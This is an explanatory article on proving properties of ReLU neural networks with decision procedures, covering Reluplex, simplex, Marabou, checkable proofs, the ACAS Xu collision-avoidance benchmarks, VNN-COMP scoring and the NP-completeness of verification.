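# Proving properties of neural networks with decision procedures, and relying on support counts when proof is infeasible

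## ReLU networks, properties and the difference between a proof and a test

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a trained network behaves in a stated way on every input of a given kind. Its main tools are decision procedures, algorithms that, given enough time, correctly determine whether a formula of a certain type has a solution. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a decision procedure for networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs) and used it to prove properties of a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones. Such proofs can take hours or days even for small networks, and some do not finish in the time available. *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Converse and colleagues, 2019) showed how to extract candidate properties from a network automatically, and suggested using data instead where proving them is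 infeasible.

### Neurons that are on or off

A feed-forward network is a stack of layers, each of which passes its output to the next. A layer multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights A, adds a vector of constants b (the biases) and applies an activation function f. In the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks*, Bollig (2026) writes a layer as f(A·x + b) and a network as the composition of its layers. In a ReLU network the activation function is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), applied to each number separately, though the output layer usually leaves its sums unchanged. A neuron is the unit that computes one number in a layer's output. A ReLU neuron is on for a given input if its output is greater than zero, and off if it is zero.

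Many classifiers end with softmax, which turns the output scores into probabilities. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so the top class is the same with or without it. Gopinath and colleagues analyse the network without softmax.

The running example is a network small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons each, and two outputs, and all its biases are zero.

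- N11 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- N12 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- N21 = ReLU(0.5·N11 − 0.2·N12)
- N22 = ReLU(−0.5·N11 + 0.1·N12)
- y1 = N21 − N22
- y2 = −y1

The outputs y1 and y2 are scores for two classes, and the network predicts the class with the higher score. For the input (1, −1), N11 is ReLU(2) = 2 and N12 is ReLU(0) = 0. Then N21 is ReLU(1) = 1 and N22 is ReLU(−1) = 0, so y1 = 1, y2 = −1 and the network predicts class 1. The table shows the same calculation for this input and four others that Gopinath and colleagues use.

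| Input (x1, x2) | N11 | N12 | N21 | N22 | y1 | y2 | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| (0, −1) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | −0.3 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 2 |
| (4, 3) | 1 | 7 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 2 |

At (1, −1), neurons N11 and N21 are on, and N12 and N22 are off. Off neurons output 0 and on neurons output their sums, so y1 = 0.5·N11 = 0.5·(x1 − x2). The same formula holds for every other input that produces these four states, such as (0, −1). At (4, 3), N21 is off and the other three are on, so the formula becomes y1 = 0.4·x1 − 0.6·x2.

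This works for any ReLU network. An off neuron outputs zero, an on neuron outputs a weighted sum plus a constant, and a weighted sum of weighted sums is again a weighted sum. Working layer by layer, Gopinath and colleagues prove that all inputs that switch on the same neurons share a single formula, W·x + b. The constant b makes this formula affine, though it is usually called linear. Because different inputs switch on different neurons, the network as a whole is piecewise linear, with one piece for each combination of neuron states that some input produces. The four neurons in the example network have 16 conceivable combinations, but only six ever occur.

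### Properties

A property is a claim of the form "every input that meets the precondition gives an output that meets the postcondition". For a network F, in symbols:

∀x: Pre(x) ⇒ Post(F(x))

The precondition usually defines a region of inputs. The postcondition constrains the output, for example by requiring that class 1 has the highest score.

A property almost never specifies everything a network should do. Bollig remarks that anyone who could write down exactly which pictures show a dog would probably not need a neural network to find them. People can write down narrower requirements, and one of the most common is local robustness, which means that small changes to an input should not change the predicted class.

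MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, is convenient for illustrating robustness. It has 60,000 training images, each with 784 pixel values, and ten labels, one per digit. Suppose a network correctly classifies one image of a 7, and let δ be a small number. The precondition is that every pixel of the input is within δ of its value in that image, and the postcondition is that 7 still has the highest score. Each choice of image and δ gives a separate property, and can determine whether the property holds. Katz and colleagues checked robustness around five arbitrary points in a collision-avoidance network. For one point, they found an input within δ = 0.05 that the network labelled differently, and proved that there was none within δ = 0.025.

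That network belongs to ACAS Xu, the unmanned-aircraft version of a family of collision-avoidance systems that the US Federal Aviation Administration has been developing. ACAS Xu takes seven inputs: the distance to an intruding aircraft, the angle to it, its relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. It gives one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one is 3 degrees per second. The system scores each advisory and chooses the one with the lowest score, unlike most classifiers, which choose the highest.

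The designers first stored the advice in a lookup table, but it needed more than 2 GB of memory, which was a concern for certified avionics hardware. They then tried replacing the table with neural networks. They divided the time to loss of separation into nine values and trained one network for each combination of these values with the five possible previous advisories. The resulting 45 networks take up less than 3 MB in total. Each takes the five remaining quantities as input and has six hidden layers of 50 neurons, or 300 ReLUs. The networks are tiny by current standards, but researchers still use them to compare tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists all 45 among the benchmarks of the field's annual contest.

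Katz and colleagues wrote ten rules for these networks as properties. One covers an intruder directly ahead of the drone and flying towards it. Its precondition is a box in the five-dimensional input space: a distance between 1,500 and 1,800 feet, an angle within 0.06 radians of straight ahead, a relative heading of at least 3.10 radians (nearly opposite), and speeds of at least 980 feet per second for the drone and 960 for the intruder. The postcondition is that "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score. This property only rules out one bad advisory in one kind of encounter. Katz and colleagues left to future work the question of whether an aircraft that follows the advisories avoids a collision.

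### The query and its three outcomes

To prove or disprove a property, a user negates it and uses a solver to determine whether any input meets the precondition and violates the postcondition.

∃x: Pre(x) ∧ ¬Post(F(x))

An input of this kind is a counterexample. For the image of a 7, a counterexample is any image within δ on which some other digit scores at least as high as 7, so the query consists of nine alternatives joined by "or". VNN-COMP specification files also describe the conditions for a counterexample, and a tool proves the property by showing that no input meets them. The solver can return three kinds of answer, and checking the ten ACAS Xu rules produced all three.

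If the query is satisfiable, the solver returns a counterexample and the property is false. One rule required the network to output either "weak left" or "clear of conflict" when vertical separation was large and the previous advisory was "weak left". Reluplex found an input on which the network did neither, which disagreed with the lookup table, and the developers planned to retrain the network. A counterexample can also show that the rule is wrong rather than the network. Another rule required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advisory when the intruder is distant and much slower, and it failed on 35 of the 36 networks tested. The rule was too strict, and the behaviour was acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advisory.

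If the query is unsatisfiable, the region contains no counterexample and the property is proved. The head-on rule was proved this way for all 42 networks to which it applied.

The remaining outcome is a timeout, which doesn't show whether the property is true. For example, one rule for an ACAS Xu network requires "clear of conflict" when the intruder is sufficiently far away. Gopinath and colleagues ran Reluplex directly on this rule with a 12-hour limit, and it timed out, although Katz and colleagues proved the rule for the same network in about 50 hours.

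The scoring at VNN-COMP reflects these differences. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a correct counterexample, gets nothing for a timeout or an "unknown", and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. When two tools disagree, the one that claims a violation must supply a counterexample, because anyone can check it by running the network on it. An "unsatisfiable" answer has no such simple check, so accepting it means trusting the solver.

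### Sound and complete

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if it settles every query given enough time. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a typical claim of both from the developers of the tool PyRAT. They say that its computed bounds always contain the network's true outputs and that, for ReLU networks, it always reaches a true or false answer given enough time.

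Completeness is possible for ReLU networks because each neuron has only two cases. If z is the sum that enters a neuron and y is its output, then either z ≤ 0 and y = 0, or z > 0 and y = z. Bollig uses this to translate a whole network into a formula of linear real arithmetic, a logic that has decision procedures. So an algorithm can, in principle, answer any query with linear conditions about a ReLU network. Some tools give up completeness for speed. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entrant in VNN-COMP 2026, searches for a counterexample, then tries to prove the property with bounds that are quick to compute, and reports "unknown" if both attempts fail.

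A sound verification method can lose that guarantee when it is implemented in floating-point arithmetic. Katz and colleagues proved the Reluplex method sound and complete for exact real numbers, but their program uses rounded floating-point numbers because exact arithmetic is at least ten times slower. They added checks on the accumulated error and acknowledged that these do not guarantee soundness. Rounding also makes it harder to decide whether a counterexample is valid. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted inputs that missed the stated constraints by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another received credit for refuting it. As Ladner and colleagues explain, the 2026 rules require the input to meet the precondition exactly. A counterexample whose output misses the required condition by no more than 0.0001 still earns points, but it cannot overturn another tool's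 proof. These disputes concern inputs very close to a boundary, and they are a reason to read "proved" as "proved for the network as the solver models it".

### All inputs, and the inputs tried

The example network shows how a test can miss violations of a property. Consider the property "if x1 > x2, the network predicts class 1". Four of the five inputs in the table meet the precondition. Three of them, (1, −1), (0, −1) and (1, 0), get class 1, so the property would hold on every input in a dataset that contained only these. The fourth, (4, 3), refutes it. The property fails whenever x1 is positive and 3/7 x1 ≤ x2 < x1. In part of this wedge the two scores tie at zero, and in the rest class 2 scores higher. The wedge takes up about one eighth of the directions in which x1 > x2. If five inputs were drawn at random from the half of a disc around the origin where x1 > x2, all five would fall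 outside the wedge slightly more than half the time.

If the precondition also requires x1 + x2 ≤ 0, N12 is off, so N21 = 0.5·(x1 − x2), which is positive, and N22 is zero. Then y1 is positive, y2 is negative and the prediction is class 1. This argument covers all of the infinitely many inputs that satisfy the precondition, without testing any of them.

Testing more inputs can strengthen the evidence for a property but cannot prove it. Earlier certification work on the collision-avoidance system used 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues judged this insufficient to prove the absence of faulty behaviour, because the networks accept a continuous range of inputs and an error can lie between the simulated points. SobolBox, another entrant in VNN-COMP 2026, uses a more sophisticated form of testing. It samples the input region evenly, uses optimisation to push the outputs towards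 their extremes, and reports "unsatisfiable" if the range of outputs it has found contains no violation. Such answers can be good evidence, but the true range may be wider than the one found, so the developer describes them as "high-confidence but unsound".

When the solver times out on a candidate property, Gopinath and colleagues rely on tests instead. They measure the property's support, in practice the number of known inputs that meet its precondition, and check whether the network's outputs on those inputs meet the postcondition. A property with a support of 100,000 and no known exception has passed many tests, but the solver has not ruled out a counterexample among untested inputs.

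## How a decision procedure proves or refutes a property

A solver works on the equations that define the network instead of running it, so it can rule out counterexamples among infinitely many inputs. Most of a query consists of linear equations and inequalities, which come from the weights and biases, the limits on the inputs and the condition on the outputs. Computers routinely solve even large sets of these. ReLUs are harder because each obeys one of two equations, depending on the input.

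### Boolean search and linear arithmetic

Reluplex is a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a type of solver that combines two programs. A SAT solver treats each inequality in a formula as a true-or-false variable and looks for values that satisfy the formula's "and", "or" and "not". A theory solver then checks whether the chosen inequalities have a common solution. For ReLU networks the theory is linear arithmetic over the real numbers.

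Given the formula "x ≥ 2 and (x ≤ 1 or x + y = 5)", the SAT solver might first pick x ≥ 2 and x ≤ 1, which satisfies the logical structure. The theory solver finds that no number meets both, so the SAT solver excludes that pair and picks x ≥ 2 and x + y = 5. The theory solver then finds x = 2 and y = 3, so the formula is satisfiable. If every choice ended in a conflict, the formula would be unsatisfiable. The solvers handle the nine alternatives in the robustness query for an image of a 7 the same way, with one alternative for each rival digit.

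### Simplex as a feasibility test

Linear real arithmetic has more than one decision procedure. Bollig, who is interested in what is decidable in principle, represents real numbers as infinite strings and uses automata that read them. Solvers for neural networks mostly build on the simplex method, a well-known way to optimise a linear objective. A solver needs only the method's first phase, which looks for any point that satisfies all the constraints.

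Simplex stores every constraint as an equation plus bounds. For example, x + y ≥ 4 becomes the equation s = x + y and the bound s ≥ 4. The list of equations is the tableau. The variables on the left-hand sides are basic, and all others are non-basic. Every variable starts at 0, so the equations hold, but some variables may be outside their bounds. Simplex corrects them with two operations:

- An update changes the value of a non-basic variable and recalculates the basic variables that depend on it.
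- A pivot swaps a basic variable with a non-basic one by solving the equation for the other variable.

The value of a basic variable follows from its equation, so simplex can't change it directly. If a basic variable is out of bounds, simplex searches that variable's equation for a non-basic variable that has room to move in a helpful direction. It pivots the two and then updates the out-of-bounds variable. If no non-basic variable in the equation has room, the equation cannot hold within the bounds and the problem has no solution.

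Suppose x lies between 0 and 1, y lies between 0 and 2, and s = x + y must be at least 4. All three variables start at 0, so s is too small. Simplex pivots s with x, which gives x = s − y, and sets s to 4. This makes x 4, which is too large, so simplex pivots x with y, which gives y = s − x, and sets x to 1. Now y is 3, above its limit of 2. Lowering y would require a smaller s or a larger x, but s is already at its minimum and x at its maximum. Simplex therefore reports that the constraints are unsatisfiable.

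### One linear problem for every combination of neurons

Simplex requires all of its constraints to hold together, so it can't represent a ReLU on its own. The obvious encoding passes the two cases of each neuron to the SAT solver, with b for the incoming sum and f for the output:

(b ≤ 0 and f = 0) or (b ≥ 0 and f = b)

Once the SAT solver has set every ReLU to active or inactive, the remaining constraints are linear, and simplex can determine whether they have a solution. With n ReLUs there are up to 2ⁿ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for an ACAS Xu network. A conflict can eliminate many combinations at once, but Katz and colleagues report that the growth is also exponential in practice, which limits this encoding to very small networks.

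Katz and colleagues also encoded the network for mixed-integer programming solvers, which optimise over linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. They gave each ReLU two variables, "on" and "off", which can be 0 or 1 and must add up to 1. The constraint f ≤ M·on, where M is a very large constant, forces the ReLU's output f to 0 when the neuron is off and has no practical effect when it is on. Similar constraints force f to equal the input b when the neuron is on. The solver still has to find the right on/off setting for each of the 300 ReLUs.

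### How Reluplex postpones the choice

Reluplex adds the ReLU relation to the theory itself, so that the SAT solver need not choose a side for each neuron in advance. Each neuron has two variables, a backward-facing b that connects it to the previous layer and a forward-facing f that connects it to the next. At first the only rule that Reluplex enforces on f is that it cannot be negative. Simplex lets variables violate their bounds temporarily, and Reluplex also lets pairs violate f = max(0, b) temporarily. It repeats the following steps:

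1. Bring all variables within their bounds with simplex. If simplex finds this impossible, the current case has no solution.
2. Look for a ReLU pair in which f differs from max(0, b). If there is none, the current values are a solution and the query is satisfiable.
3. Repair one such pair, either by setting b to the value of f or by setting f to max(0, b), with a pivot first if the variable is basic. This may push other variables out of bounds, so return to step 1.
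4. If the same pair keeps needing repairs, split the query into a case where the neuron is on and a case where it is off, and solve each separately.

Katz and colleagues found by experiment that splitting after five repairs worked well. A neuron that never causes trouble never needs a split.

Reluplex also avoids splits by tightening bounds. For instance, if f2 = f1 − y, then f2 is at least the minimum of f1 minus the maximum of y. Each new bound can lead to others. If the lower bound of b or f rises above zero, the neuron is on in every remaining solution, and if the upper bound of b falls below zero, it is off. In either case, Reluplex can treat the neuron as linear. In the ACAS Xu networks, Reluplex often had to split on only about 10% of the ReLUs, because bound tightening settled the rest.

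Sometimes tightening produces a lower bound above the upper bound, so the current case is impossible. Reluplex then identifies which split led to the contradiction. If it has made eight nested splits and the fifth caused the contradiction, it can undo the eighth, seventh and sixth immediately instead of exploring their alternatives. This is a simple form of conflict analysis, a standard technique in SAT solving.

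### A satisfiable query, step by step

Katz and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a network that has one input x, two hidden neurons and one output y. The first neuron receives x and the second receives −x. The output is the first neuron's output minus the second's, so y always equals x. (The equations in their example add the two outputs, which gives the absolute value of x. For the query in this subsection, the steps and values are the same.)

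The tableau has three equations. The variables a1, a2 and a3 must equal 0, which makes each equation describe one connection in the network.

- a1 = b1 − x
- a2 = b2 + x
- a3 = y − f1 + f2

The query is whether an input between 0 and 1 can give an output between 0.5 and 1. The table shows the values after each step.

| Step | x | b1 | f1 | b2 | f2 | y | a1 | a2 | a3 | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
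| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
| 1. Set y to 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | a3 is not 0 |
| 2. Pivot a3 with f1, set a3 to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | f1 is not max(0, b1) |
| 3. Set b1 to 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | a1 is not 0 |
| 4. Pivot a1 with x, set a1 to 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | a2 is not 0 |
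| 5. Pivot a2 with b2, set a2 to 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |

After step 2, every variable is within its bounds, but the first neuron outputs 0.5 while receiving 0. Step 3 repairs this mismatch, and the last two steps update the input to match. The second neuron now receives −0.5 and outputs 0, as a ReLU should. Reluplex returns x = 0.5 after one ReLU repair and no splits.

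### An unsatisfiable query

Suppose the input is again between 0 and 1, but the output must be at most −0.5. No input satisfies both conditions, because the output equals the input. Reluplex starts the same way as before.

| Step | x | b1 | f1 | b2 | f2 | y | a1 | a2 | a3 | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is above −0.5 |
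| 1. Set y to −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | a3 is not 0 |
| 2. Pivot a3 with f2, set a3 to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | f2 is not max(0, b2) |
| 3. Set b2 to 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | a2 is not 0 |
| 4. Pivot a2 with b2, set a2 to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | f2 is not max(0, b2) |

The values after step 4 are the same as after step 2. Setting f2 to 0 instead of raising b2 leads back to them too. Repairs alone would continue forever, which is why Reluplex needs a limit on them. When it reaches the limit, it splits on the second neuron:

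- If the neuron is off, f2 is 0. Then y − f1 + f2 is at most −0.5 − 0 + 0 = −0.5, but the third equation requires it to be 0.
- If the neuron is on, f2 equals b2, which equals −x. Then y − f1 + f2 is y − f1 − x, which is again at most −0.5.

Both cases fail, so the query is unsatisfiable. This proves the property "every input between 0 and 1 gives an output above −0.5".

Bound tightening can reach the same conclusion without a split. Since f1 is at least 0 and y is at most −0.5, f2 = f1 − y must be at least 0.5. The second neuron is then on, so b2 is at least 0.5. But b2 = −x and x is at least 0, so b2 is at most 0, and no value of b2 meets both bounds.

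### Why the answers are correct

A "satisfiable" answer is correct because Reluplex gives it only when the current values satisfy every equation, every bound and every ReLU. To show that an "unsatisfiable" answer is also correct, Katz and colleagues suppose that the query has a solution and follow it through the procedure. A pivot rewrites the equations without changing their solutions, and an update changes only the current values. Tightening removes only values that no solution can take. After a split, the solution lies in at least one of the two cases, since every ReLU is either on or off. So at least one open case always contains the solution, and simplex cannot rule that case out. If Reluplex has ruled out every case, the query therefore has no solution.

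Reluplex is complete because it could split on every ReLU at the start and run simplex on each of the finitely many linear problems that result. In practice it splits only as a last resort, and it needs two safeguards to guarantee that it stops. Simplex can pivot in circles, so it must choose variables by a rule that prevents this, such as Bland's rule, which always takes the eligible variable with the lowest index. Reluplex must also set a fixed limit on how many times it repairs any ReLU pair before splitting. Even with these safeguards, the number of steps is finite but can be far too large.

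### The 2017 experiment on ACAS Xu

Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with general-purpose solvers on two of the ACAS Xu networks. They used eight simple queries about whether a given output could reach a given value, all of them satisfiable, and allowed each solver four hours per query.

| Solver | Type | Queries solved | Time per solved query |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVC4 | SMT | 0 of 8 | – |
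| Z3 | SMT | 0 of 8 | – |
| Yices | SMT | 2 of 8 | 1 and 37 seconds |
| MathSat | SMT | 2 of 8 | 34 and 163 minutes |
| Gurobi | Linear and integer programming | 3 of 8 | 1 second each |
| Reluplex | SMT with ReLUs | 8 of 8 | 2 to 93 seconds |

Gurobi was faster than Reluplex on the three queries it solved. Its logs showed that it finished quickly when it could avoid case splits and timed out otherwise. Katz and colleagues attributed the SMT solvers' weak results to their lack of direct support for ReLUs and their use of exact arithmetic, which Reluplex avoids. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of postponing splits. It also includes no unsatisfiable queries, which are the ones that yield proofs.

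The main experiment did include them. It covered the ten ACAS Xu properties, some of which applied to many networks. The times and splits below are totals for the queries that finished.

| Rule | Networks | Result | Time (hours) | Case splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: "clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 109.6 | 1,522,384 |
| Same intruder: "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advisory | 36 | 1 proved, 35 refuted | 23.0 | 372,903 |
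| Intruder ahead and approaching: no "clear of conflict" | 42 | All proved | 7.8 | 52,080 |
| Intruder ahead, moving away more slowly than the drone: no "clear of conflict" | 42 | All proved | 3.5 | 23,940 |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5.4 | 58,914 |
| Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 50.1 | 548,496 |
| Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – | – |
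| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Refuted | 11.1 | 116,697 |
| Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Proved | 27.7 | 227,002 |
| Intruder far away after "strong left": "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 5.5 | 88,520 |

Across 171 combinations of rule and network, Reluplex proved the rule in 130, refuted it in 36 and timed out in five. The finished queries took about ten days of computing time. Even the hardest of them needed far fewer splits than the 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of neuron states. The maximum depth of nested splits, averaged over the networks for each rule, ranged from 21 to 69, so most of the 300 ReLUs never needed a split on any one path through the search.

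The time depended heavily on the size of the input region. The two rules about an intruder directly ahead cover narrow ranges of distance and angle, and checking them took five to eleven minutes per network on average. The single-network rule that timed out allows almost any distance, angle, heading and speed. The robustness checks on one network show the same effect. Around one input, Reluplex proved robustness for δ = 0.01 in 6 seconds, δ = 0.05 in 22 minutes and δ = 0.1 in about four hours. A larger region allows more neurons to be on for some inputs and off for others, which leaves more on-or-off choices to consider.

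Katz and colleagues also tried to prove robustness for all inputs at once. They placed two copies of a network side by side and looked for two inputs within δ of each other whose outputs differed by more than a set amount. This doubles the number of ReLUs and removes the restriction to a small region. The method succeeded only on small networks.

### From Reluplex to Marabou

Marabou began as a from-scratch implementation of Reluplex. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a much broader tool that no longer uses the Reluplex repair procedure by default. Marabou still searches through case splits and applies a linear solver in each case.

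Marabou's default procedure, DeepSoI, considers all violated ReLUs together instead of repairing them one at a time. It adds up how far the current values are from satisfying each ReLU and tries to reduce the total to zero, partly through random choices. For a ReLU with input b and output f, the error can be measured as the smaller of f and f − b, provided neither is negative, because this is zero exactly when f = max(0, b). During the search, Marabou replaces each undecided ReLU with a relaxation, a looser set of linear constraints that allows every input-output pair the ReLU can produce. If the total does not reach zero, Marabou splits on the ReLU with the largest estimated effect on the total. Wu and colleagues report that DeepSoI consistently outperforms Reluplex in experiments.

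Marabou also has a way to make splits with less computation. It adds a variable d = f − b to each ReLU at the start and requires d to be at least 0. It then sets the upper bound of d to 0 to assume that the neuron is on, or the upper bound of f to 0 to assume that it is off. Splits therefore add no equations to the tableau, and Marabou can undo one just by restoring the old bounds. This change cut the running time of Marabou's simplex engine by more than half.

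Another added component uses the network's layered structure, which simplex ignores because it treats the network as an unordered list of equations. In its simplest form, the component uses the ranges of one layer's values to calculate ranges for the next. In the four-neuron example network, let x1 lie between 0 and 1 and x2 between −1 and 0. Then N11 lies between 0 and 2, N12 lies between 0 and 1, and the sum entering N21, 0.5·N11 − 0.2·N12, lies between −0.2 and 1. The sum can't actually get as low as −0.2, because that would require both N11 = 0, which happens only when both inputs are 0, and N12 = 1, which happens only when x1 is 1.

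A better method tracks how each neuron depends on the inputs. In this region N11 is exactly x1 − x2, and N12 is at most 0.5·(x1 + x2) + 0.5. The sum entering N21 is therefore at least 0.4·x1 − 0.6·x2 − 0.1, which is never below −0.1. The true minimum is 0, and a single split on N12 proves this. If N12 is off, the sum is 0.5·(x1 − x2), and if it is on, the sum is 0.3·x1 − 0.7·x2. Neither can be negative in this region. Marabou's default analysis, DeepPoly/CROWN, uses such linear bounds. Marabou reruns it after every split and passes the tighter bounds to the search.

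Reluplex handled only ReLUs, and the first version of Marabou added the maximum function. Version 2.0 supports twelve types of non-linear constraint. Its complete search covers eight of them, including absolute value, sign and leaky ReLU, because each consists of a few linear pieces. Smooth functions can't be split into finitely many linear pieces, so for two of them, sigmoid and tanh, Marabou starts with a linear approximation and refines it wherever it allows false counterexamples.

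Marabou can also divide a query among several processors. It creates smaller queries either by splitting the input region or by treating the cases of individual ReLUs separately. By default, splitting the input region is an option only for networks with ten inputs or fewer, such as the five-input ACAS Xu networks. Alternatively, all processors can work on the same query with different random seeds, and the first to finish provides the answer.

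Wu and colleagues measured the combined effect of their changes by comparing Marabou 2.0 with an early version on 745 queries from four applications, using one processor core and a one-hour limit per query. Marabou 2.0 was at least twice as fast on 428 queries and at least ten times as fast on 263. Median peak memory use fell from 604 MB to 57 MB. One of the applications was a search for infinite loops in a navigating robot's behaviour. On several of these queries, the old version ran out of time, while the new one proved within 14 minutes that there was no loop. However, the new version was slower on one satisfiable query from this set, taking 36 seconds instead of 0.4.

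### Checkable proofs

Marabou is a large program that uses floating-point arithmetic, so a user may want to check its "unsatisfiable" answers. Marabou can record a proof that a separate program can verify.

The proof is a tree that branches at every case split. Each branch ends with a list of constants that shows why the case is impossible. By Farkas' lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities, if a set of equations has no solution within the given bounds, some choice of constants always exposes the contradiction when the equations are multiplied by them and added. Each equation sets an expression equal to 0, so the total must also equal 0, but the bounds keep it below 0.

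In the unsatisfiable query above, the case where the second neuron is on has these equations:

- y − f1 + f2 = 0
- f2 − b2 − d2 = 0
- b2 + x = 0

Multiplying the three equations by 1, −1 and −1 and adding them gives y − f1 + d2 − x = 0. But y is at most −0.5, f1 and x are at least 0, and d2 is at most 0 because the neuron is on, so the left side is at most −0.5 and cannot equal 0. A checker can confirm this using only the three multipliers and some arithmetic, without repeating the search that found them.

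For the ACAS Xu benchmarks, Marabou produced such proofs for 113 of 180 queries. The proofs contained more than 1.46 million final cases. Marabou's own checker confirmed over 99.99% of them, and a trusted SMT solver confirmed the rest. The size of these proofs is a practical problem. It depends on the number of splits, which can grow exponentially with the number of neurons (*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, 2025). *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) presents a way to remove unnecessary steps from Marabou's proofs and reports that this made them about ten times smaller on several benchmarks.

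### Learning from conflicts

Identifying which steps a proof needs can also speed up the search. Suppose a solver has assumed states for 40 neurons and reached a contradiction, but the proof uses only the assumptions that neuron 3 is on and neuron 17 is off. Those two assumptions will lead to the same contradiction whatever the states of the other 38 neurons, so the solver can store the rule that they cannot both hold and skip every later case that breaks it. SAT solvers have long used this technique, called conflict-driven clause learning. Reluplex used conflicts to undo splits, and full clause learning was still in development for Marabou 2.0 in 2024.

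In *PICID*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) built a verifier that does this. A modern SAT solver, CaDiCaL, chooses which neurons to assume on or off, and Marabou acts as the theory solver. When Marabou finds a contradiction, PICID traces Marabou's proof back to the assumptions it depends on and gives CaDiCaL the resulting rule. Each learned rule comes with its own proof. In the worked example, the calculation's only assumption was d2 ≤ 0, so PICID would learn that the second neuron can't be on.

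PICID writes its proofs in Alethe, a standard format for SMT solvers, so users can check them with Carcara, an independent program. Carcara uses exact arithmetic and is much smaller than PICID, though nobody has formally verified it. Isac and colleagues report that over 99% of the proofs passed the check and that PICID clearly outperformed the existing tools that produce comparable proofs. PICID wrongly answered "unsatisfiable" on one query, and the proof marked the steps that could have caused the error.

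Marabou simplifies the query before the search begins, and PICID assumes without proof that the simplification is correct. If the numbers for a case fail an internal test, PICID leaves a marked gap in the proof, which the user has to close with another solver. PICID supports only ReLU networks.

A solver could reuse learned rules in later queries. Many applications call a solver repeatedly on similar queries, for example to find the largest δ at which a network is robust. If a solver learns that two neuron states can't occur together in a counterexample within 0.1 of an image, they can't occur together in one within 0.05 either, since the smaller region lies inside the larger one. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) studies this kind of reuse.

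## Why exact verification is hard in the worst case

Reluplex settled most of the ACAS Xu queries, but no known algorithm avoids exponential growth on every network, and complexity theory gives reason to doubt that any can.

### The theorem

The theorem covers queries with one list of linear inequalities on a ReLU network's inputs and another on its outputs. Each list defines a polyhedron, a region with flat sides. Deciding whether the network maps any point of the input polyhedron into the output polyhedron is NP-complete.

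NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" answer has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that is at most a fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every other problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-complete problem has a polynomial-time algorithm, but nobody has proved it.

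Proving a property means showing that its query for a counterexample has no solution. Deciding whether a property holds is therefore coNP-complete. coNP is the class of problems in which every "no" answer has a certificate that can be checked quickly, and here that certificate is a counterexample. For true properties, no known kind of proof is always short, and none exists if NP and coNP are different classes, as most researchers expect. The exponential growth of Marabou's proofs is therefore unlikely to be avoidable in every case.

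### Why the problem is in NP

Katz and colleagues argued in 2017 that the problem is in NP because the input itself can serve as the certificate, and checking it takes one run of the network. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, pointed out that a certificate must be short, but the argument set no limit on the number of digits in the real numbers that make up the input.

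Sälzer and Lange use a different certificate, a list of which ReLUs are on and which are off. For an ACAS Xu network, this takes 300 bits. Fixing these states turns the query into a single linear problem. Simplex can be slow on contrived linear problems, but other methods solve all of them in polynomial time. The query is satisfiable exactly when at least one list gives a linear problem with a solution, because any solution to the query determines such a list.

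This argument also closes the original gap. A solvable linear problem with rational coefficients has a solution with polynomially many digits, so every satisfiable query has a short solution.

The difficulty therefore comes from the ReLUs. If a network has only ten of them, a solver can try all 1,024 on/off combinations, no matter how many linear neurons the network also has. Sälzer and Lange conclude that verification takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit.

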